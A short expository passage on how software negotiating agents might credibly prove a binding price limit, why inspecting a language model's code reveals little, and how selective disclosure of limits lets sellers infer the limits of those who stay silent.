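No animal can inspect a rival's brain, which is one reason resolve has no obvious index. Software might provide one. A buyer's agent could show that it runs a simple program that ends negotiations if the price exceeds $90, and a trusted third party could confirm that nobody can change the program during the negotiations. The threat to leave would then be very hard to fake.

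This kind of inspection favours honesty only if the inspected program controls the decision. People cannot tell what a language model will do by reading the code that runs it, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that are hard to interpret. An owner might also override the program or send a second agent to reopen negotiations.

A buyer willing to pay up to $120 would prefer to hide that limit from the seller, just as an animal in the war of attrition does badly if it reveals how long it will stay. But if buyers with low limits prove them, sellers may infer that those who refuse have higher limits. Researchers could test this by letting agents choose whether to reveal a binding limit. If only agents with low limits do so, the others can still hide their exact limits but will find it harder to pass as tough negotiators.
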